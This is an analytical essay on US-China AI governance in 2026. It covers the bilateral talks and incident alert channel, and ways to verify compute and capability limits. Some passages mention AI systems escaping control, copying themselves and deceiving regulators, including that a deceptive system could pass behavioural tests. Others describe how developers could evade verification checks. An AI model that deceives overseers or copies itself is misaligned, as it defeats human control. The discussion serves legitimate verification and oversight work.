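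Zhang and colleagues argue that frontier safety policies fit the preparation and early-warning stages. For example, a developer might announce that it will test how much each new version helps with dangerous pathogens and restrict access if the score passes a set threshold. Writing the policy and building the safeguards is preparation. Running the tests on schedule gives early warning, because a score above the threshold reveals the danger before anyone is hurt. The paper compares such measures to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

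The proposal would need new rules, since China's existing requirements deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make safety policies compulsory for frontier developers. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments in December 2024 to test models before release, and five others joined an updated version in July 2025. The updated version also calls for more attention to misuse in "frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. These commitments are so broad that companies could meet them while doing very different amounts of work.

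This route has a political advantage because a Chinese regulator could adopt threshold-based testing as an extension of domestic emergency law, without appearing to copy an American company's policy. Zhang and colleagues analyze only generative AI, but the same scheme could cover any system that can be tested for dangerous abilities.

Rules on reporting incidents also differ less between China and the West than their political systems do. China's guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The EU Code gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit for safety incidents. Officials defining a serious incident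 for an international alert could start from this existing wording.

### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, and the two governments agreed that year to keep AI from controlling decisions about nuclear weapons. Under the second Trump administration, the process restarted when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He and Xi Jinping agreed there to launch talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

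Reactions in China varied. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) credited the Beijing meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. Asia Times (2026) reports that by July, Chinese state media and commentators were saying Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the advantage.

The first session took place in September during a round of trade negotiations in the United States. China's commerce ministry described it as part of the economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Being part of the trade consultations gave the talks a working channel and regular meetings, but it also tied them to tariffs, so the AI dialogue could easily end if the trade negotiations collapsed.

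On 20 September in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes it as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

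Trump then received Xi at the White House on 24 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported the next day that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). It announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The two governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In a sense there was still no formal agreement, since a fact sheet does not bind either country.

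The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, and the White House said Xi had agreed to use the term. Chinese officials have mostly not used it. China's official account of the November meeting uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence when reporting Xi's words and "super intelligence" only when reporting Trump's. The difference in terms hardly matters for a telephone line, but an agreement that imposes obligations would need a definition that both sides interpret the same way.

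In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries' next steps to be exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is the closest either government has come to the shared evaluations that researchers have in mind. It is still a modest step, because the two sides could compare how testers write prompts and score answers without testing each other's models or seeing each other's results.

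Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told an interviewer the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An officer who launches a swarm of drones that then choose their own targets would comply with the narrower version but not the broader one.

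The official Chinese account mentions neither version. According to it, the two countries should work together to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and they will write an action plan for stable relations in general. The leaders may have agreed to more than the account records, but the military commitment is known only from Bessent's description. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained by 28 November how the commitment would work. The next opportunity is the leaders' fourth meeting, due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

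### What participants and analysts see as obstacles

Distrust is the difficulty that comes up most often. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists mistrust, competition and American accusations of AI theft among the difficulties. It also cites experts who see cybersecurity and crisis management as possible common ground. Bessent has said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead. A Chinese official might then wonder whether Washington would use an exchange about testing mainly to measure China's progress.

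Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Keeping export controls out of the alert proposal made it easier to discuss, but the dispute over chips continues alongside the talks. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions the September summit left unresolved.

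Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the alert channel or what each side would tell the other. Public statements also don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

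Distrust makes the missing threshold more serious, because a warning has a cost for the country that sends it. It may reveal a weakness in a model or embarrass a leading company. A government that weighed this up would send a warning when

$$p\,B > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the incident is dangerous to the other side, $B$ is the benefit of warning it in time and $c$ is the cost of disclosure. If $B$ is 50 and $c$ is 1, the government would warn at any chance above 2%. If it feared that its rival would exploit the information, and put the cost at 10, it would wait until the chance passed 20%. An incident with a 10% chance of being dangerous would then produce a warning from a trusting government and silence from a suspicious one. A written list of incidents that always require an alert would leave less to this private calculation.

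The governments also disagree about who should make the rules. Trump opposed global AI regulation in Shenzhen, warning that it could hold back innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, as Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports. China's foreign ministry is willing to continue the bilateral dialogue but wants the United Nations to be the main channel for global governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The two countries could avoid this dispute for a while in a bilateral agreement, but not in a common international standard.

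Limited access is another obstacle, as the tests of Kimi K3 showed. Sharing pre-release testing methods would not give Chinese testers access to an unreleased Claude or GPT model, or American testers access to an unreleased Kimi.

None of these participants or analysts names architecture as an obstacle. This is limited evidence that it isn't one, because Treasury and trade officials run the talks and have not yet reached questions detailed enough for architecture to come up. If two groups of engineers compared how they test a model, they might find technical problems that diplomats haven't thought of. The cross-border tests so far suggest that these would mostly concern prompts, tools and hosting.

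### Proposals for coordinating

Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, favors relying mainly on parallel national efforts. Each country would make its own AI safer for its own reasons, while experts exchanged methods that carry little military risk. This approach requires almost no technical common ground. China could use emergency law while the United States used company policies, and each could choose tests that suit its own models. The two sides would need enough shared vocabulary to understand each other's methods, but they could set different thresholds.

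Siddiqui and colleagues point out that even during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent unintended nuclear detonations, because each would have suffered from the other's accident. An AI system that escaped control in one country could likewise cause damage in the other. If each country works on safety separately, neither can count on the other to continue, because a government that came to think safety work was making it fall behind could quietly do less.

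The Asia Society, an American organisation with a policy institute, favours a staged official process in which governments start with easier steps and move to harder ones as trust grows. The 2026 talks could develop this way, from an alert line to an exchange of testing methods and perhaps to joint tests. The technical requirements would grow at each stage. An alert line needs an agreed list of incidents, while joint tests need the same tasks, scoring and tools, and some arrangement for access to the models. A staged process can also stall at the easier steps, with governments agreeing at each meeting only to hold more talks.

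Siddiqui and colleagues suggest dividing the subjects among three groups. Governments would discuss national security, including how to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies would handle the reliability and robustness of commercial products, subjects that are less sensitive and matter to companies that sell abroad. Scholars and scientists would explore newer ideas in unofficial meetings. This division would partly protect the routine work from a diplomatic crisis.

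But one of their suggested starting points is less promising now. They found that both countries worry about the theft of model weights, but China's leading developers now publish theirs. A promise to guard weights would mostly restrict American companies, unless it also limited what Chinese companies may release. The two sides could still discuss the subject, since TC260's framework acknowledges that people can misuse open models, but they have less in common here than the documents from 2024 suggest.

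The case for binding agreements starts from each government's incentive to defect. Suppose two governments can each release a risky model or hold it back. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both release. If only one releases, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each government does better by releasing whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), yet both end up worse off than if they had both held back. A penalty of 2 for being caught would make holding back the better choice if the chance of detection were above 50%. With certain detection, for example, a government that released alone would get 2, less than the 3 it would get by holding back.

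The argument depends on the numbers, which are invented. If releasing the model also exposed a government's own citizens to accidents, with an expected loss of 2, both governments would hold back without a treaty. Much of the disagreement between supporters of parallel efforts and supporters of binding rules is over whether self-interest is enough to make governments hold back. It may be for a model that might escape its developer's control, but it probably isn't for one that mainly gives its owner a military or economic advantage.

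Binding rules would also require the most technical common ground, because the parties would have to agree on what counts as a breach and how to detect one. Scientists from both countries have proposed some limits at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings. The red lines in their Beijing statement include AI systems copying themselves without permission and deceiving regulators. Testers can look for self-copying by watching what a system does on a closed network, whatever its architecture. Deception is harder to detect, because a system that deceives well will pass tests of its behaviour. Inspectors would want to examine its internals, which would require tools that work on that particular design and access that no government has yet offered.

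## Analyses of how an agreement could be verified

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement start with the chips, because a country would find ten thousand processors far harder to hide than an algorithm. The processors need a building, cooling and enough electricity for a small town. Checking chips depends less on a model's architecture than inspecting the model's internals would.

The most detailed proposal is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND. It examines how rival states could oversee any project that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, without learning each other's secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, analyses ways to verify several possible agreements under deliberately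 pessimistic technical and political assumptions.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk, has written an example agreement (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous research and the scale of training, while leaving current AI applications available. An earlier MIRI paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), says states might ideally allow a model only after approving a *safety case*, a structured argument that it is safe. But researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to say what such a case should contain, so the paper uses a limit on computation during *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage of training, as a proxy.

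### Four claims and seven ways to check them

Suppose a government declares that a data centre trained one model in March and served it to users in April. Under Baker and colleagues' framework, a verifier has to establish that the data centre did this work, that the work followed the agreed rules, that the same chips ran no other large job, and that the country has no large undeclared data centre.

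A government that wanted to cheat would need only one gap in verification. If verifiers would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, it would build a hidden data centre, and better tests of declared models would barely improve the chance of catching it.

Checking compliance with the rules may involve testing a model or looking inside it, while the other claims are about machines and what they did. Baker and colleagues do not rate their methods by architecture or chip type, so the last two columns below are inferences from what each method observes.

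| Method | What the checker observes | Depends on architecture? | Depends on chip type? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Sales records, serial numbers, reply times | No | Somewhat |
| Inspecting data centres | Buildings and equipment | No | Slightly |
| Monitoring power | Electricity use over time | Somewhat | Yes |
| Monitoring networks | Data passing between chips or out of the building | Yes between chips, hardly at the exit | Yes between chips, hardly at the exit |
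| On-chip records | Signed logs of what each chip ran | Slightly | Yes |
| Re-running samples | Saved stages of training, data and code | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | What staff report | No | No |

### Locating chips and measuring their power

To count chips, makers would report the serial number of each chip they sell, owners would report where it is, and inspectors would visit a random sample of the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes such visits as established but invasive. Inspectors could instead direct a live video tour of the building, which is somewhat less intrusive.

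A newer method uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Slow equipment can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer as long as the key stays inside the chip.

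This depends on who made the chip, not on whether it runs a transformer or a simulated child. American export records help to trace Nvidia's products but don't cover chips that Huawei or MetaX sells within China, so Beijing would have to let inspectors count those at the factory. One kind of chip may also do twice the work of another, so the parties would need to agree on how to convert between them.

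An inspection establishes how much computing a site could do. A checker could install power meters to find out how much it did. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips that each draw 700 watts when busy and 100 when idle, and its owner declares that they were busy half the time. They should average 400 watts each, or 4 megawatts in total. If the meters show an average of 5.8 megawatts, the chips averaged 580 watts each and were busy 80% of the time. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed when busy, the undeclared work would come to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations over 30 days.

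Architecture affects verification because a checker has to estimate how efficiently a job uses its chips. SpikingBrain's smaller version ran at 23.4% of the theoretical speed of its MetaX chips. If a developer claimed that figure for a run that reached 40%, about two-fifths of the chips' work would go unreported. Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved research problems includes predicting a workload's best achievable efficiency and expected power draw. A new architecture on a new chip is probably the hardest case, because outsiders have no earlier runs to compare it with.

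When a company rents chips, a checker could compare the capacity the cloud provider sold with the work the customer declared. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* classifies such audits as novel. They would matter for Chinese companies that rent chips in foreign data centres.

### Network traffic and on-chip records

A *network tap* copies the data that chips exchange, and a secure computer checks whether the declared job would have produced that traffic. During training, for example, chips repeatedly share the changes they calculate for the model's parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, tokens also travel to the chips that hold their experts, so the secure computer needs the model's design to predict the traffic. Taps could fit existing chips, but Baker and colleagues expect the strongest versions to need redesigned hardware around them.

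*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world. This avoids attaching a device to every server, and the link carries data in much the same form whatever chips or models the data centre uses. The method produces raw evidence of what the machines did, which a checker must then interpret. It does not help find undeclared data centres.

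Chips could also log what they run. This relies on *secure boot*, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could keep the log and sign it with a key that the owner can't read or change. A related feature, *Confidential Computing*, lets two parties combine secret information for one agreed purpose. For example, one side could supply an encrypted model and the other encrypted test questions. The chip would then run the test and release only the result.

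Confidential computing could ease the problem of access to closed models. A laboratory in Shanghai could test Claude without obtaining its parameters, and Anthropic would not see the test questions. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy tools. But both sides have to trust the chip, and a Chinese tester may suspect a hidden weakness in an Nvidia processor, as an American tester may in a Huawei one.

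Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, but Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable. They suggest giving the checker, rather than the manufacturer, the power to approve system software, publishing hardware designs for outsiders to examine, and scanning finished chips to see whether they match the design. These remedies would take years to reach most data centres, and some older chips might need replacing.

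A chip's log takes almost the same form whatever the model's architecture, because any model runs as a sequence of arithmetic operations. Someone still has to work out from the log what kind of model it was.

### What staff can reveal

Whistleblowing requires no special hardware. An agreement could protect and reward employees who report violations, and verifiers could interview staff or compare their accounts with intelligence reports. Baker and colleagues consider these methods the easiest to start with but can't say how well the methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

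A secret project is much more likely to be exposed if more people work on it. If each person had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, a project of 200 people would stay secret only 2% of the time, while one of 20 would stay secret 67% of the time. Assuming independence is optimistic, since a government that punishes one informant frightens the rest. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from a state, but such protection would be hard to guarantee in a country whose own government was violating the agreement.

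### Re-running part of a training run

Re-running randomly chosen parts of a declared training run gives the most direct evidence that the run is genuine. The developer saves the model at regular intervals and declares the data and code used between saves. The checker picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved model at the start of each, and compares the result with the next saved model.

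If a developer divides the training of a model like DeepSeek V4-Pro into 10,000 intervals and falsifies 5% of them, a checker who repeats 60 intervals chosen at random will pick at least one false interval about 95% of the time. The full training takes nearly 10²⁵ operations, so repeating 60 intervals takes about 6 × 10²² operations, or 40 hours on 1,000 chips at the speed assumed above. That is feasible, provided the checker can tell a false interval from a genuine one.

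Checking a computation by re-running it is harder on a different chip because computers round numbers. At the precision many programs use, adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged because the format has no room for the extra digit, so subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Chips from different makers, and even different software on the same chip, add long lists of numbers in different orders, so a re-run will rarely match the original exactly, even when nobody has cheated.

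Most of these differences start out tiny in a transformer without experts, but a mixture of experts can turn a tiny difference into a large one. If two experts score 0.50001 and 0.50000 and only one place is left, a rounding error can send the token to the other expert, which does a different calculation. With 60 such layers and 4 million tokens per training step, the routers make 240 million selections per step. If rounding errors flip one in a million, about 240 selections will change at every step, and the effects will carry into later steps.

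Other designs contain similar all-or-nothing choices. DeepSeek V4's indexer selects which 1,024 entries to read, and SpikingBrain rounds each activation to a whole number of spikes, so 1.4999 becomes 1 and 1.5001 becomes 2. No one has tested how much this would disturb a re-run of these models, but in principle, architecture and chip type together determine how large a mismatch a checker should accept.

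The simplest remedy is to repeat the work on the same type of chip, in a small cluster that both sides have secured. Baker and colleagues propose building such clusters for analysis. Checking an American model this way would require giving Chinese inspectors some use of the Nvidia chips that the US government tries to keep from China, though the cluster could stay in a third country.

Developers can also fix the order in which a chip adds numbers, though this slows the computation. Or they can record which experts each token used during training and make the re-run use the same ones. The checker would then separately confirm that the router's scores were close wherever the re-run would otherwise have chosen different experts. A similar log could record which way the original chip rounded borderline numbers. Storing all these choices for trillions of tokens would be expensive, so a developer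 might keep full logs only for short stretches of training and let the checker choose which of them to check.

Short re-runs also reduce the problem, since errors have less time to build up. But if the accepted margin is too wide, a dishonest developer might hide changes within it. Another open problem that Baker and colleagues list is how to design tests that catch code and data made to fool a partial re-run.

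### Counting the operations in a training run

An agreement that limits training compute needs a rule for counting it. Written as a formula, the usual rule of thumb is

$$C\approx 6\,N_{\text{active}}\,D,$$

where $N_{\text{active}}$ is the number of parameters that each token uses and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. For each parameter, processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about twice as much.

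DeepSeek V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and learned from about 33 trillion tokens:

$$6\times(49\times10^{9})\times(33\times10^{12})\approx 9.7\times10^{24}.$$

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. This estimate puts V4-Pro 3% below that threshold. Counting all 1.6 trillion parameters instead would give about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations, or 32 times the threshold.

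Active parameters give the right count of computation, because a model doesn't run the experts that a token isn't routed to. An agreement that used total parameters would treat V4-Pro like a model that needed over 30 times as many chips. It would also penalise mixture-of-experts models, which Chinese and American developers both use.

But the estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ covers only pretraining. It leaves out the later training by trial and error, and also the comparisons that attention makes between tokens, which require more computation as texts get longer. The AI Act counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data toward the total. DeepSeek also trained specialist models and distilled them into the final one. Any of these could add the remaining 3%, so V4-Pro's total is probably above the EU's threshold.

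The formula also assumes that each token uses a parameter once. For a looped model such as Ouro-2.6B, which normally loops four times, it gives only about a quarter of the true figure. An agent like TongTong has no obvious token count to put in the formula. A checker would instead have to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time, then decide whether to include the computation that simulates the agent's world. There is a good case for counting it, like synthetic data, because the simulation produces what the agent learns from.

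### Models made from other models

A developer can get a capable model without doing all the training computation itself if it starts from someone else's model. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.6 × 10²³ operations. Converting it into the smaller SpikingBrain model took another 150 billion tokens, or about 6.3 × 10²¹ operations, less than 1% of the original amount.

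If a checker counted only the computation used for the conversion, SpikingBrain would seem to show that brain-inspired models can be trained with less than a hundredth of the usual computation. The larger version, with 76 billion parameters, would be even more misleading, because its conversion took only about 1.1 × 10²² operations. A useful limit therefore has to count the computation used to create the starting model as well as the computation the new developer uses.

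The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Qwen2.5-7B, that threshold is about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. Converting it to the smaller SpikingBrain model used about a fortieth of that, so the conversion would count as a minor change under this test even though it replaced the attention in every layer.

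That is sensible if the concern is capability. It works less well if an agreement also requires interpretability checks, because even a conversion that takes few resources can force inspectors to find new places to apply their tools. A rule on interpretability could require new checks whenever the architecture changes, regardless of the resources used.

It is harder to decide how much compute to count for distillation, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another company's model. The original model's training compute contributed to the new model's ability, but counting all of it could put thousands of small models over the limit. Counting none of it would let a developer benefit from a huge training run while declaring only a small one. Limits on what a model can do would avoid this problem.

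### A limit on how well models predict text

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests common limits based on this and other measurements. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), developers would promise not to cross a limit until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them.

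The basic measure is the average *loss* on a test text of $N$ tokens:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{L}.$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Better predictions lower both. The loss is measured in nats, and dividing it by ln 2, or about 0.693, converts it to bits.

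The number of tokens depends on the *tokeniser*, the program that splits up the text, so a fair comparison has to correct for it. If $b$ is the average number of bytes per token, then

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{L}{b\,\ln 2}.$$

A loss of 2.0 nats per token equals 0.72 bits per byte if tokens average 4 bytes, but 0.90 if they average 3.2 bytes. Two models with the same loss per token can therefore differ by 25% in how well they predict the same text. The effect of a limit on loss per token would depend on the tokeniser, because a model at 0.72 bits per byte has a loss of 2.0 nats per token with the longer tokens and 1.6 with the shorter ones.

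This matters for an agreement between China and the United States because their developers use different tokenisers. Even scores in bits per byte can't be compared directly between Chinese and American news, because in the usual encoding a Chinese character takes three bytes and an unaccented English letter takes one. Both sides would have to test their models on the same texts, which should be new enough that no model has trained on them.

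OpenAI published scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for its latest models. Perplexity can't go below 1, so these must be losses or rescaled losses. Anthropic has since published its own curve, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because each company uses its own data and units.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the company's response in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the exchange of data and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic thinks a limit on pretraining would encourage companies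 to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the delay to find better ways to train models.

Pretraining loss can miss large differences in capability. Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

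Ivanov ran a broader test on open-weight models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, calculating tokeniser-independent perplexity for the base versions of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov then used a simple formula to predict each finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its base version's perplexity and its release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, or 52% of the 13.3-point yearly rise for the best open-weight models overall. The likely range for this share is 35% to 75%.

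If the same ratio held for the strongest closed models, freezing perplexity would cut the speed of progress by about half, which would be a substantial effect for a limit on a single metric. The effect might be smaller, because companies under a freeze would have more reason to improve the later stages of training.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), three forecasters from the AI Futures Project, reach a similarly mixed verdict in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They support the idea but prefer other ways of slowing AI. They think a third party could assemble a shared test text fairly easily, but that it would be harder to stop a company from making a capable model look like a poor predictor. Developers want high scores on most benchmarks, but this limit would give them an incentive to make their models seem worse. Auditors would therefore need to examine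 the training data and algorithms and try to bring out abilities that the score had missed.

A change in training method can make a model harder to audit even if its developer doesn't intend to cheat. Larsen and colleagues mention models that predict several tokens at once or fill in hidden words. Some of these don't naturally produce the next-token probabilities that the formula requires, so auditors might have to accept an approximation or train the model further before scoring it.

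Embodied agents such as TongTong have no comparable score, because what they see next depends on what they do, so there is no fixed text for every agent to predict. A tester could ask an agent to predict the next camera image, but the result would depend on the camera and the simulator. If the agent contained a language model, the tester could score that part, but the score would leave out the agent's ability to act. The measure still works for Kimi K3 and SpikingBrain, because both predict the next token. It can therefore be used across most differences in architecture, but not across a change of paradigm.

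OpenAI's leaders later endorsed limits of this kind. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. A Chinese inspector could score an open-weight model without the developer's help if its base version had been released. Scoring GPT-6 would require OpenAI's help or a confidential test on a trusted chip.

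### If a new paradigm were much cheaper

Zhu Songchun's programme aims for agents that learn from little data. If one of them matched a leading language model using a hundredth of the computation, its training might stay below a limit on compute. At the speed assumed above, 3,000 chips working for 90 days perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly the size of V4-Pro's pretraining. A hundredth of that would take 30 chips over the same period, and 30 chips fit in one room. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe are for projects with thousands of chips.

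There is no good evidence yet of a paradigm that can match language models with a hundredth of the training compute. SpikingBrain took little compute to train because it was built from Qwen, and most of the learning had already happened when Qwen was trained. The published work on TongTong doesn't show it matching a language model across a broad range of tasks. New attention designs save a lot of compute on long texts, but they reduce the total compute for training by far less than a hundredfold.

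Steady improvement in algorithms could weaken compute limits even without a new paradigm. If reaching the same ability took a third as much computation each year as the year before, a model that initially needed 10²⁵ operations, or a month on 10,000 chips, would need about 3.7 × 10²³ after three years, or a month on 370 chips. The better algorithms could come from either side, and open publication would soon spread them to the other.

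Regulators could lower the threshold as costs fall. This works for a while, but each reduction brings more universities and ordinary companies under inspection, and eventually the relevant clusters become too small to find. Regulators would also have to know how fast costs were falling, and measurements on language models would not reveal a sudden drop in the cost of another kind of AI.

Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed amount of computation can be a permanent barrier. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. States that needed more time could restrict chip production or very large experiments with new algorithms. On this view, a paradigm that needs less computation would shorten the delay a limit provides, but the limit would still be useful at first. Large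 clusters would probably remain useful too, since developers could use the more efficient method on them to build even stronger systems.

An agreement could instead limit capabilities, however few resources a developer needed to reach them. A government could test a declared agent for how much it helps an attacker and restrict it above an agreed level. For an embodied agent, measures of uplift could serve as that test, but perplexity couldn't. Testers would still have to know the agent exists, and a capability limit doesn't help them find a system in a room with 30 chips.

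Monitoring research would aim to detect the discovery itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using automatic classifiers on AI systems' prompts, tool use and outputs to detect work on forbidden subjects, and reviewing training data for banned improvements. This might work where researchers depend on large AI systems running on monitored chips, as more of them now do. It would also mean scanning what ordinary users write, and the parties would have to define the forbidden research. A definition based on language models could miss an advance in spiking networks, but one broad enough to include it could also cover much of neuroscience and robotics.

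The alternative to monitoring research is to let it continue and restrict only the use of its results. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would then build up unused improvements. Someone could steal these, or a company that left the agreement could apply them all at once and catch up quickly.

Research monitoring, like the chip-based methods, covers only chips that the checkers know about. Researchers at a small secret data centre could make an advance and use it there. The methods that don't depend on finding chips are intelligence work and whistleblowing, and both become less effective as fewer people are involved. A project small enough to run on 30 chips might need only 20 people, and in the earlier example a group of that size kept its secret two times out of three.
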